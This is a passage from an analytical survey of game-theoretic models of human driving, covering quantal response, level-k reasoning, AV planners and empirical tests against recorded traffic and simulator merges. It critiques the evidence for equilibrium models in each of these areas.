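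p = 1 / (1 + e^(λ(101p − 4)))

The table gives the solutions for two values of λ, next to the exact mixed equilibrium.

| | Each car goes | Both go | Both yield | Cost to each driver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact mixed equilibrium | 4.0% | 0.16% | 92% | 3.96 |
| λ = 1 | 6.6% | 0.43% | 87% | 4.11 |
| λ = 0.1 | 18.6% | 3.5% | 66% | 6.56 |

At λ = 1, collisions are nearly three times as frequent as in the exact equilibrium.

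These solutions treat the drivers alike. At λ = 1 there are also two in which one driver goes 98 per cent of the time and the other almost never does. Allowing for errors therefore doesn't determine who goes first.

In the gap game, errors lower the expected social cost. Closing the gap saves a driver one second whatever the other driver does, so at λ = 1 each driver closes it 73 per cent of the time. The expected social cost is then 5.46, compared with 6 when both always close.

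If one driver moves first, that driver only has to account for the other's errors. *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* (2026) models a car cutting into a lane this way. The driver who cuts in estimates how likely the other is to yield and compares the expected results. At the crossing, suppose A commits first and B then chooses between yielding at a cost of 3 and going at a cost of 100. With λ = 0.05, B fails to yield about 1 time in 130, so A does better by going. With λ = 0.03, B fails to yield about 1 time in 19, so A does better by yielding.

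Small differences in λ can therefore change what an AV should do, and λ may change during an encounter. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (2025) learns a separate λ for each distance from the point where the cars' paths cross, arguing that drivers' sense of risk affects how rationally they act.

A flexible λ makes data easier to fit but makes the fit harder to interpret. Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2021), in *Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior*, warn that λ can become a catch-all. A low value may mean that a driver makes mistakes, is indifferent between options, or has several goals, or that the model's cost function is wrong. An AV should respond differently to each of these. Extra distance protects it from a driver who makes mistakes but does little about a cost function that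 omits something drivers care about.

### Errors around a pure equilibrium

In a quantal response equilibrium, drivers must know one another's λ and solve for probabilities that are consistent with each other, which is arguably harder than finding an ordinary equilibrium. Sarkar and Czarnecki propose a simpler alternative, a pure Nash equilibrium with quantal errors. Each driver works out the game's pure equilibria, assumes that the others will play their parts exactly, and then errs. The probability of an action is proportional to

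e^(−λ·d(a))

where d(a) is the extra cost of action a compared with the driver's equilibrium action. If there are several equilibria, d(a) is the smallest of these differences.

At the crossing, A goes in one equilibrium and yields in the other, so d is zero for both actions. A then goes half the time, however high λ is. If B does the same, the result is the coin toss again, so the model describes drivers who know the equilibria but have no way to choose between them. The model makes a sharper prediction when there is only one equilibrium. If B is too close to stop, for example, going is 97 seconds worse for A than yielding, and at λ = 1 A almost never goes.

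Sarkar and Czarnecki also limit how many trajectories a driver considers. They split each decision in two, following the hierarchical planner of Fisac and colleagues. Drivers reason about each other when they choose a manoeuvre, such as turning or waiting. When they choose the trajectory for that manoeuvre, they use maxmax or maxmin, which takes less thought. Every second, the model sets up a new game that looks five seconds ahead, and drivers imagine the other car's trajectories in one of three ways:

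- one typical trajectory for each manoeuvre
- the typical trajectory and the most extreme ones that the manoeuvre allows, within the lane and the car's speed limits
- the typical trajectory and random variations on it

Suppose a driver turning left needs 4.5 seconds to clear the path of an oncoming car. The car typically needs 5 seconds to arrive if it keeps going, but could take 4 to 6. A driver who imagines only the typical trajectory turns. If drivers also imagine the extremes, a maxmin driver plans for the car arriving after 4 seconds and waits, while a maxmax driver plans for 6 seconds and turns. All three may have the same payoffs and use the same equilibrium concept. The model version that included extreme trajectories best fitted recordings from a Canadian intersection.

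### Drivers who adapt

A driver with a fixed level never learns from the other car's behaviour. In *Act to Reason*, Köprülü and Yıldız (2021) therefore let the driver change level while driving. They simulated a motorway merge with up to 28 cars and used reinforcement learning to train level-1, level-2 and level-3 drivers, each in traffic made up of drivers one level below it. They then trained a "dynamic" driver in traffic of mixed levels. Every half-second, this driver looks at the cars around it, chooses a level from 1 to 3, and follows that level's policy on whether to brake, accelerate or merge.

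The table gives the percentage of 1,050 test runs that ended in a collision.

| Surrounding traffic | Level-1 driver | Level-2 driver | Level-3 driver | Dynamic driver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One level below the driver | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.8 | |
| Same kind as the driver | 20.7 | 6.9 | 4.7 | 1.2 |
| Mix of levels 0 to 3 | 37.1 | 3.9 | 6.1 | 1.5 |

Each fixed-level driver did well in the traffic it trained in and worse among drivers of its own level. The level-1 driver was by far the worst in mixed traffic, where about nine in ten of its collisions were with the car in front. Level-0 drivers follow rules for when to brake and merge, and a driver trained only among them can crash when the others drive differently. In the junction simulations of Tian and colleagues, by contrast, level 1 was the cautious level.

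The dynamic driver probably does better both because it can change level and because it is the only driver that trained in mixed traffic. The comparison can't separate these effects because it doesn't include a driver trained in the same mixture to choose its actions directly. Even the dynamic driver crashes in 1 run in 67, far too often for a realistic model of human merging.

Sarkar and colleagues instead make the level-0 driver more sophisticated. They see no reason why human drivers would limit themselves to rules as crude as maxmax, particularly in an encounter that lasts several seconds. Their level-0 drivers don't reason about the other driver's aims, but they react to the situation. Each has a safety threshold between −1 and 1 and one of two habits. An accommodating driver waits as long as waiting meets the threshold and otherwise proceeds, while a non-accommodating driver proceeds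 as long as proceeding meets the threshold and otherwise waits. Drivers can switch habits, for example when they lose patience.

A level-1 driver can infer another driver's threshold from that driver's actions. Suppose an accommodating driver waited when the safest way of waiting scored 0.6, and later went when it scored only 0.2, perhaps because the car was by then in the middle of the junction. The threshold must lie between 0.2 and 0.6. Further observations narrow the range, and the level-1 driver plans for the thresholds that remain possible. Sarkar and colleagues call this a dynamic cognitive hierarchy.

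Their framework also includes drivers who settle for something close to an equilibrium. One kind accepts any action that is at least as safe as either the equilibrium action or the driver's own threshold. Another accepts any trajectory of the equilibrium manoeuvre that is better than every trajectory of the other manoeuvre. Unlike errors governed by λ, these deviations happen because the driver considers the action good enough.

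### Planning against an estimated level

An AV can use these models to work out what kind of driver it is facing. Tian and colleagues' planner starts with a probability for each level the other driver might have and repeats these steps every quarter of a second:

1. Compute what a driver of each level would do in the current situation.
2. If all the levels would do the same thing, leave the probabilities alone.
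3. Otherwise, find the level whose predicted acceleration and turning are closest to what the other car did. Replace its probability P by (1 − β)P + β, where β is a step size between 0 and 1, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
4. Plan a best response to the most likely level.

If two levels are equally likely at first and β = 0.5, one observation that favours level 1 raises its probability to 60 per cent, and a second such observation raises it to 67 per cent.

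Planning against only the most likely level is risky. If B is level-1 with a probability of 60 per cent and level-2 otherwise, the planner assumes that B will yield, and goes. The expected cost of going is 0.4 × 100 = 40, compared with 3.6 for yielding. Replanning every quarter of a second gives the car a chance to correct this mistake, but a planner that weights each level by its probability avoids it.

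Dai, Bae and Isele (2023), in *Game Theoretic Decision Making by Actively Learning Human Intentions*, weigh the whole belief about the other driver's level and also estimate that driver's precision. Precision determines how much a single observation should change the estimate of the level. Suppose that slowing down is 1 second better for a level-1 driver and 1 second worse for a level-2 driver. If the precision λ is 1, seeing the car slow down multiplies the odds that its driver is level-1 by 2.7. If λ is 3, it multiplies them by 20.

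Their planner also chooses actions partly to learn about the other driver. It simulates many possible continuations and adds a bonus to those that would reduce its uncertainty. One of its actions is to drift half a metre towards the next lane, as human drivers do. In a test where the other cars followed the model, the planner gave the correct level a probability above one half in 85 per cent of runs with the bonus and 80.5 per cent without it.

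In the main test, the car had to change lanes before reaching a stopped vehicle. Dai and colleagues compared their planner with one that uses a neural network to predict the other cars' movements. Each entry gives the average time to merge and the share of 50 runs that ended in a collision.

| Cars in the target lane | With the bonus | Without the bonus | Neural-network planner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
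| 1 | 5.5 s, 2% | 7.0 s, 6% | 20.1 s, 0% |
| 2 | 7.5 s, 4% | 9.0 s, 12% | 24.7 s, 2% |
| 6 | 10.2 s, 8% | 12.6 s, 12% | 31.5 s, 4% |

The planner merged about three times as fast but collided more often. There were so few runs that a single collision is 2 per cent, so the differences in safety are uncertain, but even a 2 per cent collision rate would rule out use on a road. The other cars followed a standard car-following formula and didn't reason in levels. In half of the tests they were set to yield when the AV came close. The planner's success shows that it can tell drivers who yield from drivers who don't, which it could do even if no driver had a reasoning level.

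The human driver can also make inferences about the AV. *Pride and Prejudice*, a 2026 paper on mutually communicative drivers, models a level-2 car that chooses its trajectory partly based on what it will reveal to a level-1 driver about the car's preferences. Speed, acceleration and position signal a driver's preferences even if the driver doesn't mean to communicate.

The planner that Sarkar and colleagues propose keeps every combination of driver model and safety threshold that is consistent with the other car's behaviour so far, and chooses the action with the best worst-case outcome across them. This is less cautious than guarding against everything the other car could physically do. In simulations of a parked car pulling out and a late merge before a junction, the planner succeeded often and fairly consistently across drivers with different thresholds. When a left-turning car had to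 clear a junction after the light turned yellow, success depended mostly on whether that car's driver was willing to take risks.

Errors in even a good model of the human add up over time. *Heterogeneous Decision Making in Mixed Traffic* (Wang, Fang and Zhang, 2025) analyses an AV that plans L steps ahead using a forecast of a short-sighted, error-prone human. The paper bounds how far the AV falls short of its best plan. One part of the bound reflects the AV's poor estimate of what happens after step L and shrinks as L grows, while the other reflects errors in the forecast of the human and grows with L. In the paper's numerical examples, increasing L improves the bound up to a point and then worsens it.

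Some recent planners use levels of reasoning without an explicit cost function. *ReWAM* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a neural network that predicts how the scene ahead will develop and generates the car's trajectory, then adds a second network for up to ten other road users. At each level, every road user's trajectory depends on the trajectories the previous level produced for the others, so the planner never has to solve for an equilibrium.

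On NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded driving, the original network scored 89.1 out of 100 overall. The score rose to 90.03 with one level, 90.48 with two and 90.64 with four, and a fifth level added nothing. In the 4.6 per cent of situations with the most intense interaction, the gain over the original network was larger, from 84.1 to 88.7. But NAVSIM's recorded cars don't react to the planner, so these scores show that the planner anticipates other drivers better but don't measure how well it handles their responses to its own moves.

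The levels in this system also mean something different from Tian and colleagues' levels. Ma and colleagues train every level to reproduce what the recorded drivers did, and they justify this by assuming that each driver was playing a best response to the others. This amounts to assuming that the recorded drivers were in a Nash equilibrium, even though the model is meant to avoid computing equilibria.

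## Testing equilibrium against recorded driving

Researchers have tested whether human drivers play best responses to one another, using videos of real traffic and pairs of people in a driving simulator. These tests are indirect because a Nash equilibrium is defined in terms of the drivers' costs, and the recordings show only how the cars moved. Most studies therefore assume a general form for the costs, estimate its unknown parameters from the recordings, and compare the model's predictions with those of other models. Other studies examine features of the motion that can be measured without knowing the costs, such as which driver changes speed first.

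### Turning cars in Waterloo

Sarkar and Czarnecki built a dataset of drivers at a busy intersection in Waterloo, Canada. An early version of their study compares three families of models with quantal errors, two based on levels of reasoning and one on Nash equilibrium. The models also differ in which of the other car's trajectories drivers consider. Nash equilibrium with quantal errors fitted the recordings best under the assumption that drivers consider the most extreme trajectories the other car might take.

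This result no longer held after Sarkar and Czarnecki revised the study in June 2024. The revised study covers about 4,000 road users and 44,000 decision points, and adds a fourth family of models, also based on levels of reasoning. A level-k model whose level-0 drivers follow the traffic rules now fits manoeuvres best. For trajectories, the most accurate version still has drivers considering the extremes, and they choose by maxmax. Each model's performance also depended significantly on the situation.

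This is weaker evidence against equilibrium than it looks. Suppose A has priority in the crossing game. A rule-following level-0 driver goes in A's position and yields in B's. A level-1 driver expects the other driver to follow the rules, and so makes the same choices. Drivers at all higher levels do too, which matches the equilibrium where A goes first. Apart from errors, the two models make different predictions only where the rules don't cover the situation or drivers break them. The rule-following model may therefore fit well mostly because drivers in Waterloo obey the rules.

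The ranking also depends on which competing models the researchers included. A follow-up by Sarkar and colleagues used two large sets of recorded traffic and found that more sophisticated level-0 drivers, who don't reason about others but have safety thresholds and habits, fit the data well. In both studies, a better account of level-0 drivers improved the overall model.

### Predicting whole trajectories in Washington

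A harder test is to predict where each car will be at every moment. *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections* (Khakpour, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with evening rush-hour recordings of four intersections in Washington, D.C. It estimates ten numbers for each of 819 vehicles: a preferred speed, a delay in perceiving other cars, and eight weights on factors such as hard braking, the gap to the car ahead and conflicts with crossing cars. The software tries values for these numbers, solves the game for a group of up to six cars, and compares the resulting positions with the recorded ones at each tenth of a second. It then uses the error to choose the next values to try.

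They did the same for two variants of the model that change only how the cars' plans depend on one another. In the independent variant, each car plans against a fixed forecast in which the other cars head for their destinations and ignore all other cars. In the cooperative variant, the cars jointly minimise the sum of their costs.

All three models fitted the recordings almost equally well, with average position errors of 1.00 metres for the Nash model, 1.03 for the independent variant and 1.05 for the cooperative one. Each has ten adjustable numbers per driver, enough to reproduce what a driver did, so these errors give little reason to prefer one model.

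A traffic simulator has to handle drivers who aren't in its data, so Khakpour and colleagues also tested how well their model predicts such drivers. They assigned each car the average values of other drivers who made the same kind of movement, such as a left turn at a signal, and gave the model only the car's starting state and route. In a ten-fold cross-validation, they predicted each tenth of the recorded groups with averages from the other nine tenths. The table gives the average position errors in metres. A car has an interaction partner if another relevant car comes within 20 metres.

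| Model | All 819 cars | 521 cars with a partner | 298 cars without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nash | 7.45 | 7.62 | 7.16 |
| Independent | 7.78 | 8.09 | 7.23 |
| Cooperative | 7.77 | 8.04 | 7.31 |
| One learned reward for all drivers | 8.38 | 8.55 | 8.10 |
| SUMO, a rule-based traffic simulator | 11.06 | 10.68 | 11.72 |

The Nash model outperforms the independent variant by 0.47 metres for cars with a partner and by 0.07 metres for the others, as we would expect if drivers take each other's reactions into account. Khakpour and colleagues conclude that the drivers are best described as anticipating each other while pursuing their own objectives.

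The Nash model reduces the independent variant's error by only 4 per cent, or 6 per cent for cars with a partner. About 90 per cent of the squared error is in the direction of travel, so the models mostly get a car's timing wrong rather than its path. Part of this error comes from traffic lights, because the recordings don't include their phases. Using average weights also distorts the predictions, because a driver with average weights doesn't drive like the average of real drivers. On a separate set of 96 cars, this made the simulated cars average 3.72 metres per second, against 3.20 in the recordings.

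The advantage also disappeared in an easier version of the test on the same 96 cars, in which the models were given each car's final position but not its arrival time. All five had average errors between 4.09 and 4.41 metres, and none was significantly better than the others. The cooperative variant had the lowest average error, and the Nash model came fourth.

The independent driver plans as if other drivers ignore everybody, which makes it a level-1 driver in the level-k model. The test therefore shows that equilibrium predicts somewhat better than one step of reasoning. It doesn't include equilibrium's closest competitors, which are models of drivers who reason two steps or make quantal errors.

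Khakpour and colleagues checked whether their solutions are equilibria. For 93 to 94 per cent of cars in the converged solutions, the best alternative plan they found reduced the car's cost by no more than 1 per cent. The search for alternatives started close to the solution, so this result supports only a local equilibrium. More importantly, they checked the plans the model computed, not the trajectories people drove. They use the equilibrium to compute how a conflict unfolds, "not as a claim that drivers solve games".

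### A weight that the recordings cannot reveal

One of the ten numbers is the conflict weight w, which sets how strongly a driver avoids crossing cars. It enters the driver's cost through this term:

(w/6) × (sum of e^(−d²/18) over three look-ahead times)

Here d is how far apart the two cars would be, in metres, if both held their speed for another 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Each part of the sum is 0.61 at a distance of 3 metres, 0.011 at 9 metres and less than 0.0001 at 13 metres. The typical predicted distance between crossing cars in the recordings was 9 to 13 metres, so the term was almost always close to zero whatever the value of w.

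Khakpour and colleagues varied each driver's w from 10 to 1,000 and solved the games again. For a typical driver, the error in predicting the trajectory changed by only 0.06 metres, and when the model knew the end point and arrival time it did not change at all. The recordings therefore fit both a driver who hardly minds a near miss and one who minds it a great deal. The estimated weights were about three times higher at the intersection without signals than at the others, but they are too poorly determined for this to show that drivers there were more careful.

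The weight matters once cars get close. The researchers took 12 recorded pairs of cars on crossing or merging routes and shifted one car in time so that both would reach the conflict point within two seconds of each other. This produced 93 scenarios, far tighter than the recorded encounters, in which both cars followed the game and replanned every half-second.

| Setting | Scenarios ending in a collision | Median smallest gap |
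| --- | --- | --- |
| w = 10 | 48% | −0.15 m |
| w = 100 | 43% | 0.39 m |
| w = 1,000 | 12% | 2.11 m |
| w = 1,000, higher steering weight, stiffer barrier against contact | 0% | 2.18 m |

A negative gap means that the cars overlapped. Collisions remained at w = 1,000 because the model's penalty for contact was limited, and close to a crash, braking was worse for a car than taking the penalty. Any finite crash penalty has this weakness, including the 100 seconds in the crossing game.

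Khakpour and colleagues recommend estimating only the weights that the recordings determine and choosing the others to meet safety and comfort targets. When they did this for the conflict and steering weights, the prediction error fell slightly, from 7.45 to 7.29 metres. This approach is sensible for building a simulator, but an engineer has then chosen the higher conflict weight, so the absence of collisions is not evidence of how human drivers avoid them.

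### Who changes speed first

Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Game Wisely*, looked for signs of simultaneous (Nash) and leader-follower (Stackelberg) decisions in six public datasets of recorded traffic, without estimating any costs. They extracted 11,879 interactions in which cars followed one another, merged or had crossing paths. They counted an interaction only if at least one car's speed changed markedly.

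They then compared each car's speed with a reference in which the car keeps to its lane and slows only for things like curves and stop lines. A driver counts as changing behaviour at the moment the car's speed starts to differ from this reference by more than 0.3 metres per second for at least 0.4 seconds. The interaction is concurrent if the two drivers' changes all fall within 0.4 seconds of each other, and sequential otherwise.

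Depending on the dataset and interaction type, 34 to 59 per cent of interactions were concurrent and 34 to 55 per cent were sequential. In most of the others, only one driver changed behaviour. The order was stable in 80 to 100 per cent of the sequential interactions, though an order that reversed once still counted as stable. Li and colleagues conclude that no single game structure fits all driving. They see support for simultaneous-move models in the concurrent interactions and for leader-follower models in the stable order of the sequential ones.

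The timing is weaker evidence than this suggests. In a Nash equilibrium between trajectories, the drivers choose their plans at the same time, but A's plan can be to speed up now and B's to brake two seconds later, which an observer would see as a leader and a follower. Two level-1 drivers who reach the crossing together both brake at once, which looks concurrent, but "both yield" isn't an equilibrium. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't establish what drivers know, what they want or whether they are in equilibrium.

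Li and colleagues also measured whether a change by one driver led to a change by the other. On average, it did in only 41 per cent of the pairs they could assess, from 27 per cent in the data released by the AV company Waymo to 48 per cent on German highways. In the remaining 59 per cent, the other driver had already changed speed. These were not drivers who ignored the car that changed, because the calculation excluded pairs without any response. If each pair counts once in each direction, as the definition suggests, the share could hardly exceed one half. When B reacts to A, the pair counts as a response in only one direction, because A changed first.

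The speed of the responses is more informative, because about 64 per cent came within 0.4 seconds, which is very little time to notice that another car has changed speed, decide what to do and move a foot. Khakpour and colleagues estimated a typical perception delay of 1.3 seconds, though the recordings only partly determine that number. Many of the supposed responses therefore probably came from drivers anticipating each other or reacting to the same thing, such as a queue ahead. Only anticipation would fit an equilibrium, but both explanations produce the same timing.

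### Two people and one merge

In recorded traffic, nobody controls how the cars start out or what the drivers want. In *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) controlled the starting positions and much of the incentive. They put nine pairs of people in a simulator in which two lanes merge into one. The participants saw the track from above, could only accelerate or brake, and could not see or hear each other. They were told to keep their initial speed of about 10 metres per second and to avoid a collision, which brought a 20-second penalty. Neither car had the right of way.

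The cars started in a tunnel, where the participants could watch both cars but not control them. The cars would always collide if neither participant acted after the tunnel. The researchers created 11 starting conditions by varying the cars' speeds and their projected headway, which is how far ahead one car would be at the merge point if both kept their speed. Each pair drove every condition ten times, for a total of 990 trials, 28 of which ended in a collision.

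The starting condition largely decided who went first. In five of the eleven conditions, the same driver went first in every trial without a collision, whichever pair was driving. When neither driver had an advantage, the outcome was split almost evenly. The researchers fitted the following formula for the odds that the left driver would merge first:

ln(odds) = −0.32 + 1.15 × headway − 3.41 × speed difference

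The headway is in metres and the speed difference in metres per second, and both are positive when they favour the left car. With a headway advantage of 4 metres and equal speeds, the left driver goes first in about 99 per cent of trials. If the left car is 0.8 metres per second faster and the projected headway is zero, its driver goes first in only about 5 per cent of trials. To arrive at the same moment, the faster car has to start further back, so its driver sees the other car ahead.

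Every trial without a collision had one driver going first and the other yielding, as in the two pure equilibria of the crossing game. The starting positions apparently determined which equilibrium the drivers played. Most drivers acted as soon as they gained control, and typically one accelerated while the other braked. They had therefore formed compatible expectations before either could see the other react. A convention for choosing an equilibrium is supposed to produce such expectations, and here one emerged without anybody stating a rule. But each pair merged 110 times, so the participants may have learned each other's habits, which strangers on a road can't do.

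The result also affects estimates of how considerate drivers are. Siebinga and colleagues cite a study of recorded merges that labelled highway drivers "rude" if they overtook the merging car and "courteous" if they slowed down for it. If positions and speeds mostly determine who goes first, these labels may reflect the cars' positions and speeds rather than the drivers' character. The same concern applies to social value orientations estimated from merges.

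The details of the driving fit equilibrium models less well. Many of these models assume that drivers continuously adjust their acceleration to minimise a cost function, often the squared difference from a preferred speed, which produces smoothly curved speed profiles. The participants' speed profiles looked like triangles, because drivers typically held one level of acceleration for a while, then abruptly switched to another. Siebinga and colleagues interpret this as satisficing, in which a driver keeps a plan until it is no longer good enough. They advise caution in using game theory to predict drivers' behaviour.

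The triangular profiles are evidence against the usual smooth costs, but weaker evidence against optimisation in general, because a driver who dislikes moving the pedal would also hold it steady for a while. A modeller could add a cost for each change of acceleration and get similar profiles. It is hard to tell from the profiles alone whether this would describe the driver better or just repair the model.

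### A model without equilibrium

Later in 2023, the same researchers proposed an alternative. In the model of Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour*, neither driver knows the other's costs or solves a game. Each driver goes through these steps:

1. Plan a trajectory that balances comfort against keeping the preferred speed.
2. Watch the other car's position, speed and acceleration, and form a belief about where it will be over the next few seconds, expressed as probabilities.
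3. Calculate the risk, which is the probability that the cars will overlap if the plan goes ahead.
4. If the risk exceeds an upper threshold, make a new plan that brings it down. If the risk stays below a lower threshold for long enough, return to normal driving. Otherwise, keep the current plan.

The thresholds vary from driver to driver, and they shift with the situation so that the driver behind has more reason to act. Drivers also communicate through their cars' motion. When one car brakes, the other driver's belief changes, which changes the risk that driver perceives.

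The researchers fitted the thresholds to the simulator experiment and then simulated the same 990 trials. The model had 29 collisions, and the human drivers had 28. The average gap at the merge point was 4.8 metres in the model and 4.5 metres in the experiment. The model also reproduced the triangular speed profiles and the pairs in which one driver did nearly all the work of avoiding the collision. But speed differences affected who went first less strongly in the model than among the human drivers. In a few trials, a simulated car came to a complete stop after both drivers had braked, which never happened in the experiment.

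Siebinga and colleagues think the model's mechanisms probably correspond to those of human drivers, because it matches behaviour at several levels at once, from pedal use to who goes first. It does match more of the data than a model that only predicts who yields. But they fitted and evaluated the model on the same trials, chose ten further parameters by hand, and didn't fit an equilibrium model for comparison. The experiment therefore shows that a model without equilibrium can reproduce this kind of merging, but not that it predicts the behaviour of new drivers better than an equilibrium model would.

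### Costs estimated from the behaviour they explain

All these models have adjustable parameters, and a good fit means less the more freely a modeller can adjust them. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality*, for example, uses a quantal response model of a car turning left across an oncoming car. The turning car chooses among three levels of acceleration and the oncoming car among five, which gives 15 combinations. Each driver's payoff is a weighted sum of safety, efficiency and traffic rules. The researchers calibrated the model on 70 per cent of 819 video frames from drone recordings of two intersections in Florida. The calibration finds the weights and precisions that make the recorded choices most likely, recalculates the equilibrium probabilities with those values, and repeats both steps until the probabilities settle.

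In simulations that started from recorded positions, the researchers found this model more realistic and efficient than models based on Nash equilibrium. But it had several advantages in the comparison. Its weights can differ for each of the 15 combinations, which gives the two drivers 90 weights between them, and its precision can differ with each driver's distance from the point where the paths cross. The payoff for traffic rules is always 0.5 for the turning car and 1 for the other. With fixed weights, this constant would cancel out when payoffs are compared, but because the weights vary, it acts as an adjustable bonus for each combination. The researchers also kept the values that scored best on the test data, so the test wasn't independent. A quantal response equilibrium with infinite precision is a Nash equilibrium, so with the same payoffs, allowing other precisions can't worsen the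 fit to the calibration data.

The gap game shows why a good fit may be weak evidence of what drivers want. If 73 per cent of recorded drivers close the gap, they could be selfish drivers with a precision of λ = 1, for whom closing saves one second. They could also be drivers with a social value orientation of 20° and a precision of λ = 3.9, whose weighted saving from closing is cos 20° − 2 sin 20° = 0.26. More recordings of the same situation can't separate the two explanations, because they only make the estimate of 73 per cent more accurate.

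A change in the situation can distinguish a model of selfish drivers from a model of considerate ones. If closing the gap delayed the other driver by three seconds instead of two, selfish drivers would still close it 73 per cent of the time, but considerate drivers would do so only 42 per cent. A controlled experiment like the merging study lets researchers change the stakes. Testing a model on new drivers, as in Washington, guards against fitting the quirks of individuals, but if the new drivers face the same situations, two models that give drivers different objectives can pass the test equally well.

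Some parts of the costs don't affect choices. Suppose whenever one driver keeps a gap, cars from a side road push through it and delay the other driver by an extra two seconds. The gap game then has these costs.

| | B keeps | B closes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A keeps** | 4, 4 | 4, 3 |
| **A closes** | 3, 4 | 3, 3 |

Closing the gap still saves a driver one second whatever the other does, so selfish drivers behave exactly as they did in the original game, whether they play a Nash equilibrium, reason in levels or make quantal errors. But the social cost is now 8 when both keep the gap and 6 when both close it. The equilibrium, which was the worst outcome in the original game, is now the social optimum, and the price of anarchy falls from 1.5 to 1.

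Records of selfish drivers' choices cannot show which of the two games the drivers were in. A model fitted to those choices can identify the game only because the modeller assumed a form for the costs, and that assumption determines whether the equilibrium is wasteful. To identify the game from driving data, a researcher would have to measure the delays directly, including when both drivers keep the gap. If drivers nearly always close the gap, those cases will be the rarest in the recordings.

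## Do bad equilibria describe real drivers?

Two drivers who jam a merge or stall at a crossing may both be reasoning well. In the gap game, two drivers who reason perfectly both close the gap, which is the outcome with the highest total cost.

A driver who departs from equilibrium can make things better or worse. If one driver in the gap game absent-mindedly keeps the gap, the total cost falls from 6 to 5, though that driver loses an extra second. At the crossing, where both equilibria are good, the total rises from 3 to 200 if the driver who should yield goes, and to 8 if the driver who should go yields. So evidence that people don't play equilibria would not show that traffic is better than equilibrium predicts, and bad traffic would not be evidence that they do.

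Researchers disagree about why drivers fail to reach the best joint outcome. Some think selfish drivers end up in bad equilibria, while others blame limited reasoning. A third group uses equilibrium only as a way of calculating, and a fourth doubts that drivers optimise against one another at all.

### Selfish drivers in bad equilibria

The case for treating bad equilibria as descriptions of real drivers is that drivers can often reach them with very little reasoning. In the gap game, a driver only has to notice that closing the gap saves a second, which doesn't require solving the game in their head. In route choice, commuters can find the quicker road by habit.

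The crossing is harder, because each road user's best choice depends on the other's. Some evidence comes from pedestrians. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) tested the Sequential Chicken model, in which two road users approach the same spot and repeatedly choose whether to continue or slow down, weighing a collision against lost time. In a controlled experiment with a physical AV, pedestrians' yielding followed the S-shaped curve that the model predicts. This supports the model, but pedestrians who yield whenever the danger exceeds a personal limit would also produce an S-shaped curve if that limit varied a little between encounters.

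Engle and colleagues found that simulated cars mostly collided when they followed different equilibria, and they suspect that the same mismatch contributes to some human crashes. They point to accidents in which a driver "fails to judge other driver's path or speed". According to the reports they cite, this contributes to at least 13 per cent of accidents in the United States and 11 per cent of fatal accidents in the UK.

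Those figures are an upper limit on what mismatch could explain, and probably a generous one. Suppose A pulls out in front of B. A may have seen B correctly and expected B to brake, which is a mismatch. Or A may have thought B was 6 seconds away when B was 4 seconds away, in which case the drivers might have agreed about who should go if both had seen the distance correctly. The accident category covers both cases, but only the first involves choosing between equilibria.

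Of the equilibria, the mixed one describes real drivers worst. In the crossing game's mixed equilibrium, both cars yield in 92 per cent of encounters, so nearly every meeting would begin with a standoff. When pairs of people drove 990 merges in a simulator, no car came to a complete stop. Equilibrium is a more plausible description if drivers usually play the same pure equilibrium and occasionally act on different ones.

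### Drivers who can't reason that far

Sarkar and Czarnecki call the assumption of complete rationality "too strong" for human driving. Drivers have little time to think, and their habits, biases and preferences affect what they do. Their example is a driver who misjudges when an amber light is about to turn red. A planner that expects a best response doesn't allow for this mistake, so an AV using it at that junction would not be safe.

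Limited reasoning also explains the standoff between two level-1 drivers at the crossing. A model of drivers who play pure equilibria can produce this standoff only by assuming that the two drivers follow different equilibria.

The cause matters in practice because different causes need different remedies. A countdown on the traffic light helps a driver who misjudges the amber, but it doesn't help drivers in the gap game, who already understand their situation and would act differently only if their incentives changed or they had a binding agreement.

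The argument that drivers' reasoning is limited is stronger than the direct evidence for it, because the level-k model that best fitted the manoeuvres in Sarkar and Czarnecki's recordings mostly makes the same predictions as an equilibrium.

Models of limited reasoning can also be wrong. Wolff (2023), in *Heuristic Centered-Belief Players*, tested them on simple discoordination games, which reward players for not matching each other. None of the popular behavioural models predicted the most common pattern of choices. One of them, noisy introspection, in which players think about each other's thinking with more error at each further step, accounted for about half of the individual observations. Drivers who meet at a crossing also need to choose differently from each other, so these models may fail there too.

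### Equilibrium as a way of calculating

Khakpour and colleagues avoid the dispute by using equilibrium in their traffic model as a way to calculate how cars move, "not as a claim that drivers solve games". A simulator has to decide which car passes first and what path and speed each car takes. Rule-based simulators need separate rules for the order and for the motion, and they need more rules as more kinds of road user are added. Solving a game gives both the order and the trajectories in one calculation.

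On this view, many of the usual objections matter less. A solver may find only a local equilibrium, but Khakpour and colleagues consider that enough to resolve a conflict lasting a few seconds. It is also not a serious problem that the game has several equilibria. Their solver starts with every car driving at its preferred speed and ignoring the others, and this starting point partly determines which equilibrium it reaches. In pairs where one car waited for a gap in front of or behind another, the model reproduced the recorded order in 7 of 8 cases. However, it had been given each car's end point, which makes the order much easier to get right.

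Whether the model is true matters, even for a practical tool, when the tool is used to predict behavior on roads that haven't been built. Engle and colleagues suggest that engineers could use their algorithm to assess the safety of a new intersection or traffic island before construction. There are no recordings of drivers at an unbuilt junction, so the assessment depends on the assumption that drivers will adapt to the new layout as players of a game would. Drivers whose habits happened to look like an equilibrium at the old junction may instead keep those habits at the new one.

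### Drivers who watch for risk

Siebinga and colleagues reject two assumptions they find in game-theoretic models of merging, namely that drivers are rational maximisers and that drivers don't communicate. In their model, drivers react to perceived risk without working out how the other driver will respond.

These drivers perceive speeds imprecisely, and become less certain about the other car if it behaves inconsistently. This can cause failures that don't come from the drivers' cost functions. In two simulated trials, the left car accelerated and the right car began to brake in response, but then the left car braked too. With both cars slowing down, the left car had to stop completely to stay safe.

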